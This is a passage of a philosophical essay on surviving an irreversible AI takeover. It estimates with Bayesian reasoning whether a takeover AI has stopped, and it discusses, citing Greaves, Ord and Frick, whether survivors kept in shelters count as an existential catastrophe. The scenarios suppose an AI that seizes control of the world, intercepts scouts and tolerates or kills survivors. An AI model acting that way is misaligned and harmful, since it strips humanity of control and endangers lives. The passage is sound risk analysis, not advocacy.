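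People in hiding also need to know whether the AI has stopped. Suppose they think there is a 50% chance that it has, and they listen to the radio for a year and hear nothing. If the AI has stopped, silence is certain. If it is still running but mostly uses cables and narrow laser beams, silence might be 80% likely. The chance that it has stopped then rises only to

0.5 / (0.5 + 0.5 × 0.8) = 56%

A second year of radio silence would add little evidence, because an AI that had no use for radio in the first year would probably have none in the second.

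A scout could learn more. If a running AI would catch 60% of scouts, a safe return would raise the probability that the AI has stopped from 50% to 71%. But if the AI was still running, it might follow the scout home. A scout who did not come back might have met the AI or had an accident. The occupants may end up deciding when to leave based on how much food is left, which is not evidence of whether the AI has stopped.

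*Concepts of existential catastrophe* (Greaves 2023) describes a similar case, "Secret lock-in", in which a totalitarian regime uses AI to take over the world and only its inner circle knows that it can never be removed. Everyone else organizes resistance and reasonably hopes to win. Greaves's intuition is that the catastrophe happened when the regime took over, and that people who later learned the truth would only be discovering it. By the same reasoning, an irreversible AI takeover would already be an existential catastrophe while people sheltering in a mine were still reasonably planning to come out.

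### Whether survival without power is enough

The philosopher Nick Bostrom, who introduced the term "existential risk", applied it to more than extinction, and later included permanent stagnation, in which people survive but never develop much further. In *The precipice*, Ord (2020) counts a dystopia that nobody can escape alongside extinction and permanent collapse. In an interview with Andy Fitch, Ord gave the examples of people reduced forever to foraging and of a "world in chains" under a totalitarian regime.

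Under both definitions, an existential catastrophe has still occurred if a few hundred people survive under a permanent AI ruler. This is true even if they have a slight chance of recovery, since *Clarifying existential risks and existential catastrophes* quotes Ord as including cases where "some remote chance of recovery" remains. The survivors might also live comfortably, as Sienicki and Sienicki note that people could permanently lose their influence over the future while remaining prosperous.

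One definition Greaves considers makes the boundary more precise. Under it, an event is an existential catastrophe if it destroys a large fraction of the expected value of humanity's future, where "large" might mean 50% or 90%. Suppose a takeover leaves survivors with a chance *r* of a full recovery, and the future is worth almost nothing without one. The takeover then destroys a fraction 1 − *r* of the expected value, so it is not an existential catastrophe if *r* is at least 10% with a 90% threshold, or at least 50% with a 50% threshold. At the 3% from the chain of conditions, it would be an existential catastrophe with either threshold.

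A refuge could be worth building even if its chance of success were below the threshold. If a recovered civilization would contain a trillion future lives, a one-in-a-thousand chance of recovery would be worth a billion lives in expectation. This argument assumes that adding happy lives makes the world better, which many philosophers dispute. Greaves also points out that views giving strong priority to reducing suffering are less likely to count early extinction as bad. On such a view, a captive population living in misery might be worse than no population.

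Mogensen's *Philosophical Considerations Relevant to Valuing Continued Human Survival* contrasts the argument from future lives with the idea that people should conserve things that are already valuable, including humanity. Frick's *On the survival of humanity* (2017) develops that idea. It discusses the view that humanity has final value, meaning value for its own sake, and that the appropriate response is to try to sustain it. On this view, 150 people in a mine would preserve something of great value even if they never recovered.

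How much bunkers, hibernation and remote colonies would preserve depends on what humanity is. According to Frick's *'Humanity'*, most people, when pressed, think of humanity as something closer to a corporate body, separate from its members, than to all the humans alive. Frick leaves open what would count as its survival. If humanity includes its languages, arts and ability to govern itself, people whom an AI kept in a shelter might preserve only part of it.

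Handfield argues that the main reasons for prolonging the species come from the attachments and projects of its last few generations, while impartial reasons may eventually favour ending it. If he is right, people in a refuge would have good reasons to carry on for the sake of their children and whatever they had begun, even with no prospect of regaining control of the planet.

These views could lead survivors to opposite decisions. For example, an AI might tolerate a village of survivors for as long as it stays a village, while trying to rebuild industry would have a 10% chance of restoring civilization and a 90% chance of getting everyone killed. Someone who cares mainly about humanity's long-term potential should favour trying, because almost none of that potential remains in the village, but anyone who values humanity's continued existence for its own sake has a strong reason not to try.
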